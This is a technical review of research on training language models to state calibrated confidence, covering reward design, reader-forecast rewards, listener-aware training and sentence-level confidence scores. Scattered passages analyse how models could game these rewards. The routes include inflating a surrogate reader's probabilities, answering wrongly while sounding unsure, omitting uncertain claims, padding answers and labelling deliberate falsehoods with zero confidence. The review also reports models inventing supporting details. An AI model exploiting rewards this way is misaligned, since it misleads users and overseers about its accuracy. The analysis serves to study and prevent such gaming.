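Safe rewards differ in how much they punish overconfidence relative to underconfidence. Under the combined reward, a model with a 0.7 chance of being correct loses 0.04 in expectation, compared with saying 70%, whether it says 90% or 50%. Integrating the original threshold scores without first multiplying by $1-t$ gives a different reward, in which a correct answer earns $c$ and a wrong one earns $c + \ln(1-c)$. The same model then loses 0.13 by saying 90% but 0.05 by saying 50%, so a model that is unsure of its own chances does better to err on the low side.

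Tan and colleagues order a range of safe rewards by the bias they predict each will produce, from overconfidence to underconfidence. Rewarding correctness alone is at the overconfident end, since the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. The reward just described is at the underconfident end, and the combined reward is in the middle. They trained three small models with rewards from across the range, and the models' biases mostly followed the predicted order. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format.

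Such a choice could be useful where overconfidence does more damage than underconfidence, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. On DeepMath, the reward at the underconfident end gave accuracies of 0.33, 0.23 and 0.29 on easy, medium and hard problems, compared with 0.53, 0.39 and 0.42 for rewarding correctness alone. Accuracy fell this much even though a model can never gain from deliberately answering incorrectly under that reward.

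A likely reason is that a reward can be safe and still offer little incentive to improve accuracy. A small increase in $p$ raises the expected reward at a rate of $V'(p)$, which is 1 for correctness alone, $2p$ for the combined reward and $-\ln(1-p)$ for the underconfident one. These rates are 1, 0.8 and 0.51 at $p = 0.4$, and 1, 0.1 and 0.05 at $p = 0.05$. Both confidence rewards therefore give the least incentive to improve on questions the model rarely gets right, where it has the most to learn. In these experiments, the combined reward has so far lowered accuracy by at most a few points.

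Wu and colleagues also tried a weighting that emphasizes thresholds close to 0 and 1, which produces a clipped log score. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model trained with this weighting was less well calibrated than the one trained with the combined reward (smoothed ECE 0.075 against 0.032) and less accurate (70% against 76%). But withholding low-confidence answers improved its ratio of right to wrong answers more than it improved the other model's. A developer who mainly wants to filter out errors for cautious users might reasonably prefer this weighting.

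All of these rewards rely on a grader that can tell right answers from wrong ones, and Tan and colleagues warn that the grader's mistakes can affect the model's confidence. They also leave open what a model should do when the supplied material doesn't answer a question. It could say "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess with close to 0% confidence and explain what is missing. Their theory covers only single answers that are either entirely right or entirely wrong.

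## Training on the forecasts that readers make

A paragraph about Murakami contains many claims, some more certain than others, so it can't be marked right or wrong as a whole or scored on a single confidence. Band and colleagues instead score a reader's forecast. The reader reads the paragraph, receives a question about its subject, and says how likely each possible answer is. The question has a definite answer, so a proper scoring rule can grade the forecast, and the grade becomes the reward for the model that wrote the paragraph.

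### What makes a text calibrated

Let $q$ be an open request, such as "Write a paragraph about Haruki Murakami", and let $z$ be the model's reply. Later, the user needs the answer to a question $x$, such as what year Murakami was born. The *reader function* $f(x,z)$ maps the question and the text to a probability for each possible answer. If the text gives the year as "probably 1949, possibly 1948", a reader might put 70% on 1949, 20% on 1948 and 10% on all other years. We write $f(x,z)_y$ for the probability the reader gives to answer $y$.

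Band and colleagues call a model *linguistically calibrated* for a reader if its texts lead that reader to make calibrated forecasts. In the strictest version, across the cases where the reader assigns a given set of probabilities to the possible answers, the answers must be true with those frequencies. A weaker version, *confidence calibration*, applies only to the answer the reader thinks most likely. Among questions where the reader gives that answer a 70% probability, it must be right 70% of the time.

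Under this definition, whether a phrase is calibrated depends on how the reader interprets it. For example, a model uses "probably" well if the reader takes it to mean 70% and the claims it marks are true 70% of the time. The same text can be calibrated for someone who takes every statement literally but miscalibrated for someone who discounts whatever a chatbot writes. If readers treated a stated 90% as 75%, a model trained on their forecasts would learn to overstate its confidence so that they would forecast 90%.

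### What calibrated forecasts guarantee

Suppose a quiz player loses 1 point for a wrong answer and 0.3 for passing, so they should answer only when the most likely answer has at least a 70% chance of being right. After reading a model's texts, the player is 90% sure of the answers to 50 questions and 50% sure of the answers to another 50. They answer the first 50 and pass on the rest. Before seeing any results, they can calculate that they should expect to lose $50 \times 0.1 + 50 \times 0.3 = 20$ points. If their forecasts are calibrated, they will lose 20 on average. They would lose 30 if they answered everything or passed on everything.

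Band and colleagues prove a general version of this, building on earlier work about calibration and decisions. For any such answer-or-pass problem, confidence calibration guarantees that the reader can estimate their loss accurately in advance. It also guarantees that treating the forecast's probabilities as correct does at least as well as using any other confidence threshold. The strictest form of calibration extends both guarantees to every kind of decision. A reader who believes unhedged statements that are right only 63% of the time has neither guarantee. Over 100 questions, this reader expects to lose nothing but loses 37 points.

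But the guarantee compares different ways of using the same forecasts and doesn't promise that the forecasts are any good. Texts that left the reader 50% sure of every favourite would satisfy it, provided half the favourites were right. This is the blanket hedge again. What discourages it is the reward, which is the log score

$$R = \ln f(x,z)_y,$$

where $y$ is now the true answer. The score is highest when the reader is certain of the truth, so a text gains by being informative as well as by being calibrated.

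### Why vagueness loses

Suppose the reader wants to know Murakami's year of birth, and the truth is 1949.

- A text that names 1949 as the likeliest year and leaves the reader 60% sure of it scores $\ln 0.6 = -0.51$.
- A text that says only that he was born around the middle of the century might leave the reader with 20 equally likely years. The reader then has 5% on the truth, and the text scores $\ln 0.05 = -3.0$.
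- A text that flatly gives 1948 might leave the reader with 1% on the truth, for a score of $\ln 0.01 = -4.6$.

A reward that penalizes only falsehoods would have given the vague text as high a score as any true text. With a reward based on readers' forecasts, the vague text scores much lower than the hedged but specific text.

The model doesn't know the truth when it writes, though, so the expected score matters more. Suppose it assigns a probability of 60% to 1949, 25% to 1948 and 15% to 1950. If its text gives the reader those same probabilities, the expected score is −0.94. If it states 1949 so firmly that the reader puts 98% on it and 1% on each of the other two, the expected score is −1.85. The vague text scores −3.0 whichever year is right. In this example, firmly stating one year scores better than the vague text whenever that year has more than about a 35% chance of being right,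 but conveying the model's actual probabilities scores better than either.

### The training procedure

Band and colleagues base a model's rewards on quiz questions. Ideally, they would use the real decisions its users make, but tracing those is impractical.

1. **Write open requests.** Each example starts with a question and answer from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, turns the question into an open request. For example, a question asking which novel has a young hero who hides in an apple barrel on board ship becomes a request for a paragraph about that novel. The answer is *Treasure Island*.
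2. **Sample paragraphs.** Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, writes eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests.
3. **Summarise them with confidences.** Claude 2 merges the eight paragraphs into one and attaches a confidence to each claim according to how often it occurs. If six of the eight name the same book, the summary should give that book about 75%. Some of the confidences are numbers and others are phrases such as "I am fairly sure".
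4. **Fine-tune on the summaries.** Llama learns to write such a summary directly from the request, in one attempt.
5. **Train a surrogate reader.** Claude 2 would be too slow and expensive as the reader during reinforcement learning. So it first reads the fine-tuned model's paragraphs on a further 20,000 questions, under instructions to ignore what it already knows, and gives its forecasts. Two smaller networks then learn to imitate it. One lists every answer the paragraph proposes to the question, and the other assigns each answer a probability.
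6. **Run reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model writes paragraphs for 40,000 more requests, and PPO adjusts it to raise the reward from the surrogate reader.

The surrogate judges each candidate answer separately, so nothing forces its probabilities to add up to 1. A model could exploit this by writing a paragraph that leads the surrogate to give 90% to several rival answers at once. The full reward therefore includes a *normalisation term*:

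$$R = \ln \tilde f(x,z)_y \;-\; \lambda\,\Bigl|\,1 - \sum_{y'} \tilde f(x,z)_{y'}\Bigr| \;+\; C,$$

where $\tilde f$ is the surrogate's forecast. Suppose a text inflates all the probabilities by a factor $k$ above 1, starting from a proper forecast. The log score rises by $\ln k$ and the penalty by $\lambda(k-1)$. Since $\ln k$ is always smaller than $k-1$, inflation loses whenever $\lambda$ is at least 1. Band and colleagues prove that the whole reward remains strictly proper for any $\lambda$ above 1, and they set it to 5. At that setting, doubling every probability gains 0.69 and costs 5.

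The constant $C$, also set to 5, doesn't change which text scores best, but it reduced reward hacking in the paper's experiments. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 limits how far the model drifts from its fine-tuned version.

### What the reward pays for

The surrogate gives probability 0 to any answer the paragraph doesn't name. Training replaces this 0 with 0.0001 to keep the logarithm finite, which gives a score of −9.2. Leaving out the true answer therefore carries twice the penalty of the confident error in the Murakami example, so omission and vagueness both score very badly.

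This gives the model a strong reason to name unlikely candidates. If a paragraph leaves out a candidate that has a small chance $q$ of being right, adding it with its proper probability improves the expected score by roughly $q\,(\ln q + 9.2 - 1)$, where the 1 accounts for the probability taken from the other candidates. The break-even probability for naming another candidate is therefore only about 0.03%. The trained model's paragraph about the barrel of apples gives 75% to *Treasure Island*, 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% to *Tom Sawyer* and 5% to some other book. Like the combined reward for short answers, this reward encourages the model to guess and to label its guesses.

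Training does much less to prevent false claims in the rest of the model's paragraph. Each text is tested on only one question, and the request already shows which one. Training penalizes a false claim about something else only if it changes the reader's forecast. In a sample paragraph on Tay-Sachs disease, the trained model puts 70% on the correct gene, HEXA, and 30% on another gene, GAA. It then adds, with only "I believe" and no probability, that GAA encodes an enzyme called beta-glucuronidase, which is wrong.

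### Results on quiz questions

The main comparison is with a version of Llama 2 7B that Band and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning to include the correct answer in its paragraph. This factuality-trained model's output includes no confidence levels, so the evaluation treats each answer as 100% confident. In the table, the simulated reader is Claude 2, and each cell gives accuracy followed by ECE.

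| Test | Reader | Factuality-trained | Fine-tuned on summaries | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Simulated | 63.3%, 0.37 | 61.0%, 0.17 | 64.7%, 0.11 |
| TriviaQA | Human | 59.6%, 0.40 | 57.4%, 0.16 | 60.1%, 0.12 |
| Jeopardy | Simulated | 64.1%, 0.36 | 62.5%, 0.16 | 65.7%, 0.09 |
| SciQ (science exams) | Simulated | 56.1%, 0.44 | 54.9%, 0.31 | 56.9%, 0.21 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | Simulated | 38.0%, 0.62 | 38.5%, 0.39 | 38.9%, 0.34 |

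The model learned to express doubt without losing accuracy. The evaluation counted a paragraph that proposed no answer as a fully confident error, so the model couldn't have improved its scores by abstaining. Most of the improvement in expected calibration error (ECE) came from fine-tuning on the summaries, and reinforcement learning then improved both accuracy and ECE on every test.

The ECE gap between the trained model and the factuality-trained one is less impressive than it looks. When every answer counts as 100% confident, ECE equals the error rate, and almost any sensible expression of doubt will reduce it. A reader who knew that the factuality-trained model was right 63% of the time, and assigned 63% confidence to everything it wrote, would have an ECE near 0.

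The summaries themselves are a more demanding comparison. Sampling eight paragraphs from Llama at test time and having Claude summarise them gave an ECE of 0.11 on TriviaQA and 0.30 on SciQ. The trained model matched that result on TriviaQA and had a lower ECE on SciQ, using a single response and no help from Claude. GPT-4, a far more accurate model, had an ECE of 0.21 on TriviaQA when Band and colleagues simply asked it to state probabilities.

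On TriviaQA, readers of the trained model's answers have a wide range of confidences that mostly match the accuracy at each level. The low ECE therefore doesn't come from hedging every answer the same way. But Band and colleagues don't give a Brier loss or AUROC for these forecasts, so it's hard to say how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Biographies and less precise claims

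The biography test is harder because the score doesn't depend on a single question. Band and colleagues asked the models to write a paragraph about each of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. The models had not been trained on biographies. Claude 2 split the paragraphs into claims, removed subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia. It assigned probabilities to phrases such as "likely" using a short list from an earlier study of how people interpret them.

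| Model | Share of claims correct | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality-trained | 39.9% | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned on summaries | 44.5% | 0.30 |
| After reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4, asked for probabilities | 76.0% | 0.21 |

The confidences carried over to claims throughout the text, though with considerable error. The rise in accuracy is more surprising, since the factuality-trained model was trained specifically to be correct. Band and colleagues attribute the rise to the fact that the calibrated models tend to make more claims that are less "precise" but still correct.

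The vagueness that the reward was supposed to discourage appears in the paper's sample biographies of Rory Byrne, a designer of Formula One cars. The factuality-trained model gives a birth year and dates for his career moves. The calibrated model gives no dates and uses "certain" only for the claim that he has had a profound impact on the development of the cars. That claim may well count as correct, but readers learn little from it.

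The training reward probably allowed this because it depends only on the answer to the quiz question. It strongly encourages the model to be specific about the title of the book with the apple barrel, but not particularly about anything else. Asking several questions about each text, without letting the model know which ones, would encourage it to be specific about more of the content, though each question would need its own answer key.

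### Literal readers and quiz questions

The human results come from unusually careful readers. Band and colleagues chose them from 117 crowdworkers who tried a sample question, keeping the 15 who did best on two tests. They told these readers to interpret the paragraphs literally and to ignore what they already knew. They later dropped five whose answers agreed poorly with Claude's, which left ten people to read three paragraphs on each of 1,008 questions. Some of the agreement between human and simulated readers therefore comes from this selection.

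However, the confidences that people reported on the trained model's paragraphs correlated less with Claude's (0.63) than with each other's (0.89). The ECE was almost the same for people and Claude, so these differences seem to have largely averaged out.

Telling readers to ignore their own knowledge makes sense in an experiment, which would otherwise measure what they know about trivia. But a doctor reading a clinical note will combine it with what they already believe, and the combination may not be calibrated even if the note is. The readers also made no decisions. The claim that their forecasts would lead to better decisions depends on the theorem, which assumes that the test questions resemble the questions people actually face.

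Most of the confidence levels that mattered were also stated as numbers. Turning "a 75% chance it is *Treasure Island*" into a forecast is close to copying, so a small surrogate does it well. Band and colleagues leave open whether models and people would agree as closely on what ambiguous phrases mean.

A model can also learn to exploit a surrogate by finding wording that raises its score without informing human readers. The KL penalty discourages this. Band and colleagues also took the five versions of the model with the highest surrogate reward and chose the one with the best ECE under Claude, which would have exposed any version that scored well only with the surrogate. The human results suggest that exploitation wasn't serious here, though longer training or a stronger model might lead to more of it.

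### Training for a listener who accepts or rejects

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) presented a simpler version of the idea at about the same time. Its reader, called a listener, only accepts or rejects an answer, based on how confident the answer sounds, and doesn't give probabilities. Signs of confidence include explicit statements, such as "I'm 80% sure", and indirect signals, such as an authoritative tone or a lot of detail.

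They sampled ten responses from Mistral-7B, a small open model, to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. A second copy of Mistral acted as the listener. Telling it to ignore its own knowledge didn't work well, so they deleted the answer from each response and left it to judge the wording around the gap. They then ranked the four possible outcomes:

1. a correct answer that the listener accepts, level with a wrong answer that the listener rejects
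2. a correct answer that the listener rejects
3. a wrong answer that the listener accepts

The model was trained with DPO on about 14,000 pairs built from this ranking. The table shows results on 1,000 new questions. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the listener accepted.

| Model | Training | AUROC | ECE | Precision | Recall | Abstained |
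|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Correctness only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 8.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Listener-aware | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 25.3% |
| Llama3-70B | None | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 12.9% |
| Llama3-70B | Correctness only | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 12.2% |
| Llama3-70B | Listener-aware | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 32.8% |

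The large rise in AUROC is the main success, because it shows that the trained models tended to sound surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. Before training, both models sounded about equally sure of everything.

The ranking violates Tan and colleagues' second condition for a safe reward, because it places a rejected wrong answer above a rejected correct one. A model could therefore get the top rank every time by answering wrongly and sounding unsure.

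DPO probably limits the damage, because it learns from a fixed set of prepared answers and doesn't search for new ways to score well. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that accuracy stayed roughly level on the questions the models still answered, but abstention rose steeply, even though no training example contained an abstention. The abstentions were at least well placed, since the untrained model did much worse than usual on those questions.

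A further test used 100 questions and five crowdworkers, and left out answers the workers already knew. The workers accepted 31 correct and 32 wrong answers from the original Mistral, and 30 correct and 17 wrong answers from the trained one. The user in the earlier 100-question example, who gains 1 from a true answer and loses 2 from a false one, would score −33 with the original model and −4 with the trained one. Ignoring the model altogether would score 0, which is still slightly better.

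On TruthfulQA, listener-aware training raised Mistral's truthfulness score from 0.27 to 0.55 and lowered its informativeness score from 0.99 to 0.90. Training on correctness alone gave scores of 0.39 and 0.97. Some of the gain in truthfulness therefore came from saying less, which is expected when the training ranks a listener accepting a wrong answer as the worst outcome.

The training could also encourage the model to invent details, because listeners find detailed answers more convincing and the training checks only whether the short answer is right. In a manual check of 100 responses, the trained model added more details than the original, mostly to correct answers. The original model sometimes supported its answers with made-up memories, such as having read about an event at school. The trained model could also be rude. It gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." when it answered, with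 100% confidence, that the attack on Pearl Harbor happened in December.

### Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

An accept-or-reject test fixes a single threshold, but users differ in how much an error harms them. To account for these differences, *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Behavioral Alignment Score, which averages Kalai and colleagues' threshold scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A correct answer with stated confidence $s$ then earns $s$, and a wrong one earns $s + \ln(1-s)$.

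When Tan and colleagues trained with this reward, which is at the underconfident end of their range, accuracy fell. As a metric, it gives 0 for ignoring the model, so a negative score means that users would, on average, do better without the model.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues applied the score to twelve models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. All twelve scored above zero on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and below zero on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. Llama 3.3 and a medium-sized Mistral model had nearly the same accuracy and ECE on SimpleQA, but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26. Llama scored lower because it tended to give wrong answers with nearly 100% confidence. Such errors barely affect ECE but would badly hurt a cautious user.

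Simple changes helped a great deal. Asking Llama for three candidate answers with probabilities, and taking the most likely, raised its score to −0.25. Recalibration, which replaces each stated confidence with the model's actual accuracy at that confidence level on separate questions, raised it to 0.02.

Llama's recalibrated confidences scored about the same as stating one fixed confidence for every answer would have. A model that is right with probability $p$ and always states $p$ as its confidence scores $p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average. Llama answered 19.4% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.020 by stating 19.4% every time. Its recalibrated confidences scored 0.024, give or take 0.007. Recalibration turned harmful overconfidence into something close to a blanket hedge, because Llama's confidences contained little information about which answers were right. To do better,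 a model needs training or more evidence to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### How people read expressions of doubt

All of these methods assume that a person's conclusion will roughly match the one produced by the simulated reader or the formula. *U-Lens (2026)*, a project to help users handle uncertainty in long answers, cites earlier experiments in which expressing doubt in words changed people's trust, their reliance on the model and their performance on tasks. Whether these change in the right direction depends on the wording and on how good the confidence estimates are.

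Models and people don't use the same scale when they express uncertainty in words. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected published human ratings of 115 expressions, from "impossible" at 0 to "definite" at 0.99, averaging 336 ratings each. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 add such expressions to their answers, and used the human ratings to predict which answers were right. The predictions were clearly better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, they were worse than chance, so a person who took the words at their usual meaning would have been misled.

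Models often use "possible", for example, to express much less doubt than people take it to mean. Duan and colleagues correct for this by giving each expression a value learned from how often a given model is right when it uses that expression. Software can apply these values, but a person reading a chatbot's answer can't be expected to, so the model's wording has to change, which is the purpose of reader-based training.

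The grammar of a hedge can also affect how much readers rely on an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more effectively than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. A surrogate that only extracts a probability might treat the two phrases the same.

Their experiment tested how detailed a model's confidence scores should be. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw a confidence score for the whole answer, each reasoning step, or each word.

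People agreed with the model more often when they saw scores for single words. Scores for the whole answer or for each step didn't raise agreement, but made people less confident in their own answers. Those who saw scores for each step also did less checking of their own, such as searching the web or following links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

This is discouraging, but the experiment wasn't a fair test of calibrated confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the kind of confidence that current methods produce, which is often high even when the answer is wrong, and the questions were hard for anyone without medical training. The experiment shows that displaying doubt changes what people do, but not whether they would decide better if the doubt matched the chance of error.

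### Learning from real readers

Building in known human biases can make a simulated reader more realistic. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games (2026)* trains a language model to play someone who updates their beliefs imperfectly, for example by giving new evidence too much or too little weight. Equations from psychology and economics specify what such a person would believe after each piece of evidence, and the model gets a reward for matching that belief. A developer could then train a writer against a mixture of such readers instead of a single literal one.

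Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, fit their simulated reader to real decisions instead. In their task, people judge whether a person or an AI wrote a short social media post. A model supplies a few hints, such as "Look for informal emotive language", but is not allowed to give a verdict.

They collected 21,263 judgments from 2,452 volunteers, who saw hints from leading models and were right only 51.3% of the time. They then trained a small network to predict how people would judge a given post with given hints. On new posts, it predicted 71.0% of individual judgments correctly. Because people often disagree about the same post, even the best possible predictor would have been right only about 73% of the time.

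The reward has the same form as Band and colleagues' score. If the simulated reader gives probability $p$ to the correct judgment, the reward is $1 + \ln p$, with a floor of −5 and small penalties for length and for drift from the original model. Shu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from 2026, and then randomly assigned 693 new participants to hints from one of four training methods. The accuracy figures are adjusted for differences between participants and between posts.

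| Training method | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated reader fitted to human judgments | 63.7% |
| Simulated reader fitted to a language model's judgments | 55.1% |
| Preferences of a language model | 51.0% |

The fourth method, which rewarded the model for classifying the posts correctly itself, also did at least 8 points worse than the best.

The first two rows differ only in whose judgments trained the simulated reader, so the gap between them is good evidence that a language model can be a poor substitute for a person. When Qwen played a participant, it was right 76.4% of the time because it could often recognise AI writing without useful hints, so its judgments were a poor guide to which hints people need. The task was easier for Band and colleagues' surrogate, since most of their texts stated the candidate answers and their probabilities outright.

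It's less clear why the hints worked. The rules forbade stating a verdict, but a hint's wording can imply one. Pointing to "neatly balanced" phrases suggests a machine, and pointing to informal language suggests a person. The reward encourages the model to pass on its own judgment this way, and participants might have done better than 63.7% if they could have copied Qwen's verdicts. The hints also didn't state a confidence level, so the experiment shows that training on human decisions can improve those decisions, but not that it makes people's confidence more accurate.

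## Stating a confidence for each claim in a long answer

Band and colleagues grade each paragraph on a single quiz question, so a false claim about anything else can go unpenalized. A more direct method is to have the model state its confidence in each claim, and to check every claim.

### Passage, sentence or claim

Suppose a biography makes ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is about 35%, but on average nine will be true. A single confidence for the whole biography could reasonably be 35% or 90%, and neither figure helps the reader find the claim most likely to be wrong. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) point out in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* that someone who has to accept, reject or check individual statements can't act on an overall confidence of 0.7.

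A developer can combine the confidences for single claims into one for the whole answer, but can't recover the separate confidences from the combined one. Wu and colleagues combined a model's confidences in the steps of a mathematical solution either by taking the lowest or by multiplying them all. They rewarded the model only according to whether its final answer was right, but its confidence in the individual steps still improved. Taking the lowest worked better for judging single steps, and multiplying for judging the whole solution.

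Confidence scores are most informative when given for each claim, but this usually requires a second model to split the text into claims. Scoring whole sentences is easier, because the model can add a number to each one while writing. But a sentence can be partly right. "Murakami was born in Kyoto in 1948" has the right city and the wrong year, so a checker might rate it 5 out of 10. A confidence of 5 is then ideal for this sentence, but also for one with an even chance of being entirely right. The reader can't tell these cases apart, or see which half of the sentence to check.

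Giving a confidence for each claim doesn't help when the model is confident in false claims. Abbasli and colleagues estimated these confidences without training, from the model's own assessment of each claim and the claim's agreement with other sampled answers. For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, this gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for a recalibrated confidence in the whole response. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, the ECE was 0.412 for claim-level confidence and 0.118 for whole-response confidence. GPT-4o treated many of the misconceptions as true, so its confidence in each claim was also high.

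### Training a model to rate its own sentences

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, chose the sentence as their unit. Their training questions came from WildHallucinations, a set of 7,919 subjects that people had asked chatbots about. They first fine-tuned the model on examples in the right format, then used GRPO as follows:

1. The model writes a paragraph about a subject and ends each sentence with a confidence from 0 to 10.
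2. A checker compares each sentence with web search results and rates its truth from 0 to 10. During GRPO, the checker is a frozen copy of the original model.
3. The scoring procedure divides both numbers by 10, which gives a confidence $c_i$ and a factuality score $f_i$ for each of the $n$ sentences.
4. The average log score over the sentences becomes the reward for the whole paragraph.

The reward is

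$$r = \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 + \frac{f_i \ln c_i + (1-f_i)\ln(1-c_i)}{R_{\max}}\right),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is a normalising constant and $\lambda$ sets the overall scale. Because the log score is proper, the model does best by stating the rating it expects from the checker, on average.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two other penalties, based on the absolute and the squared difference between $c_i$ and $f_i$. The log score gave the lowest calibration error, at 0.025, compared with 0.108 for the absolute difference and 0.087 for the squared difference.

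The paper also mentions informativeness as a secondary goal of the reward, but the reward code in its appendix has no term for it. The extra content term there is a small bonus for correctness, 0.15 times the factuality score, so it slightly favours true sentences even when they are uninformative.

A second version uses DPO. The original model writes a paragraph without confidences, and GPT-4o rates each sentence. The chosen answer is this paragraph with GPT-4o's ratings as the confidences, and the rejected answer is the same paragraph with a random wrong number after each sentence. Since the two answers differ only in their numbers, training puts little pressure on the model to change its sentences. However, this version ignores the size of an error. If GPT-4o rates a sentence 8, a 7 counts as wrong just as a 0 does.

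### What an average over sentences leaves open

Under the log score, a sentence that is almost certainly false, and marked as such, scores as high as one that is almost certainly true, apart from the small correctness bonus. If a sentence is either wholly true or wholly false, and the model honestly states its probability $p$ of being true, the expected log score is $p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is −0.33 at both $p = 0.9$ and $p = 0.1$.

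At $p = 0.6$ the expected score is −0.67, so the model loses most on sentences it is unsure about. Suppose a paragraph has one such sentence, which gives a birth year, and three easy sentences at 90%. The average expected score is −0.41. Leaving out the birth year raises it to −0.33, and adding six more easy sentences instead raises it to −0.36. The model can therefore increase its reward by omitting uncertain claims or by padding the answer with easy ones.

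LoVeC's reward also appears to break Tan and colleagues' second condition for a safe reward, because at the lowest confidence a false sentence earns far more than a true one. In their experiments on short answers, rewarding the log score alone reduced accuracy to zero. A model trained with LoVeC could similarly write obvious falsehoods and give them a confidence of 0.

This doesn't seem to have happened. Zhang and colleagues found that the trained models' text was about as long and as factual as the untrained model's. If a model had switched to writing deliberate falsehoods, factuality would have dropped. The text was also no more repetitive, and its vocabulary was no narrower. The researchers read 100 samples from each trained model and found no copied prompts or stock templates.

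One reason may be that the starting model rarely writes a sentence it can identify as false, so GRPO has few examples to reinforce. Training also made only one pass through the data, and a longer run could give a different result.

But these checks would probably miss vagueness. "He was born in Japan in the twentieth century" is as long as "He was born in Kyoto in January 1949" and at least as likely to be true. A model could make many such replacements without much change in the length, factuality or varied vocabulary of its answer. Counting the specific facts in each paragraph would be a better test.

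The method also leaves false sentences in the answer. In one sample about stiff person syndrome, an autoimmune disease, the DPO model writes that doctors commonly treat the syndrome with antibiotics for an underlying bacterial infection. The model gives this false claim a confidence score of 2. The low score is a useful warning, but readers who miss it get dangerous advice.

A sample about American rules on expert evidence shows the opposite failure. The model assigns a confidence of 8 to the false claim that a Supreme Court decision gave a panel of scientific advisers the job of assessing such evidence. Two sentences later, it assigns a 5 to another false claim, and then a 10 to the correct claim that the trial judge is the gatekeeper.

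### Results on WildHallucinations

Zhang and colleagues tested their models in two ways. In one, the model adds confidences to a fixed text, so every method rates the same sentences. In the other, the model writes both the text and the confidences. GPT-4o rated the sentences for truth. On a sample of 312 sentences, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average of two human annotators' ratings. The rank correlation between the two annotators was 0.91.

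The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. The calibration error is a version of ECE for graded ratings. The rank correlation is 1 if sentences with higher confidence always have higher factuality, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Method | Text | Brier loss | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.09 |
| LUQ | – | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.57 |
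| Fine-tuning only | Fixed | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.51 |
| GRPO | Fixed | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.57 |
| DPO | Fixed | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.60 |
| GRPO | Its own | 0.060 | 0.082 | 0.63 |
| DPO | Its own | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.62 |

The untrained model shows why calibration error isn't enough. Its error of 0.060 is lower than the GRPO model's on its own text, but its confidences are almost unrelated to which sentences are true. The error is low because those confidences happened to be close to the average truth of this dataset. On biographies, which are harder, the untrained model's calibration error rose to 0.241 and its rank correlation was 0.01.

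LUQ samples several answers to the same question and measures how far they agree. Its Brier loss is more than twice that of the GRPO model on fixed text, but its rank correlation is the same, so GRPO's advantage is mostly that its confidence scores are on the right scale. Recalibrating LUQ on separate questions would probably remove a good part of the difference.

Still, LoVeC takes much less compute than LUQ because it generates only one answer and doesn't compare samples. It was about 20 times faster on 792 test subjects with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google.

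The two methods also seem to capture different information, since averaging LUQ's confidence with the DPO model's raised the rank correlation on biographies from 0.67 to 0.73. A developer who can generate the extra samples may want to use both.

LoVeC's training data came only from WildHallucinations, but its advantage over LUQ held on two other sets of long answers. On biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, the GRPO model had a Brier loss of 0.085 on fixed text, against 0.200 for LUQ. On PopQA, which covers people, cities, films and companies, the losses were 0.113 and 0.167. The rank correlations again differed by about 0.01 or less.

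TriviaQA's short questions were a harder test. The GRPO and DPO models had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.71, while Rewarding Doubt, which Stangel and colleagues trained on that dataset, had 0.86. A gap of 15 points is large, although Zhang and colleagues describe their result as close to that of Rewarding Doubt. However, their models were trained on about one thirtieth as many examples, all from a different task. The fine-tuned model had the lowest ECE, 0.02, but an AUROC of only 0.56.

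Reinforcement learning also seems to have taught the model that the confidence numbers form a scale. After a true sentence, the GRPO model's most likely next numbers, in order, were 10, 9, 8, 7 and so on. The fine-tuned model's were 10, 0, 1, 4 and 8, as if the numbers were unrelated words.

Liu and Wang (2026) are less optimistic about using GRPO for this. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, they argue that answers in the same group make different claims, so differences in their rewards reflect the claims more than how good the stated confidences are. They also found that combining truth and calibration in one reward led the model to state high confidence in every claim.

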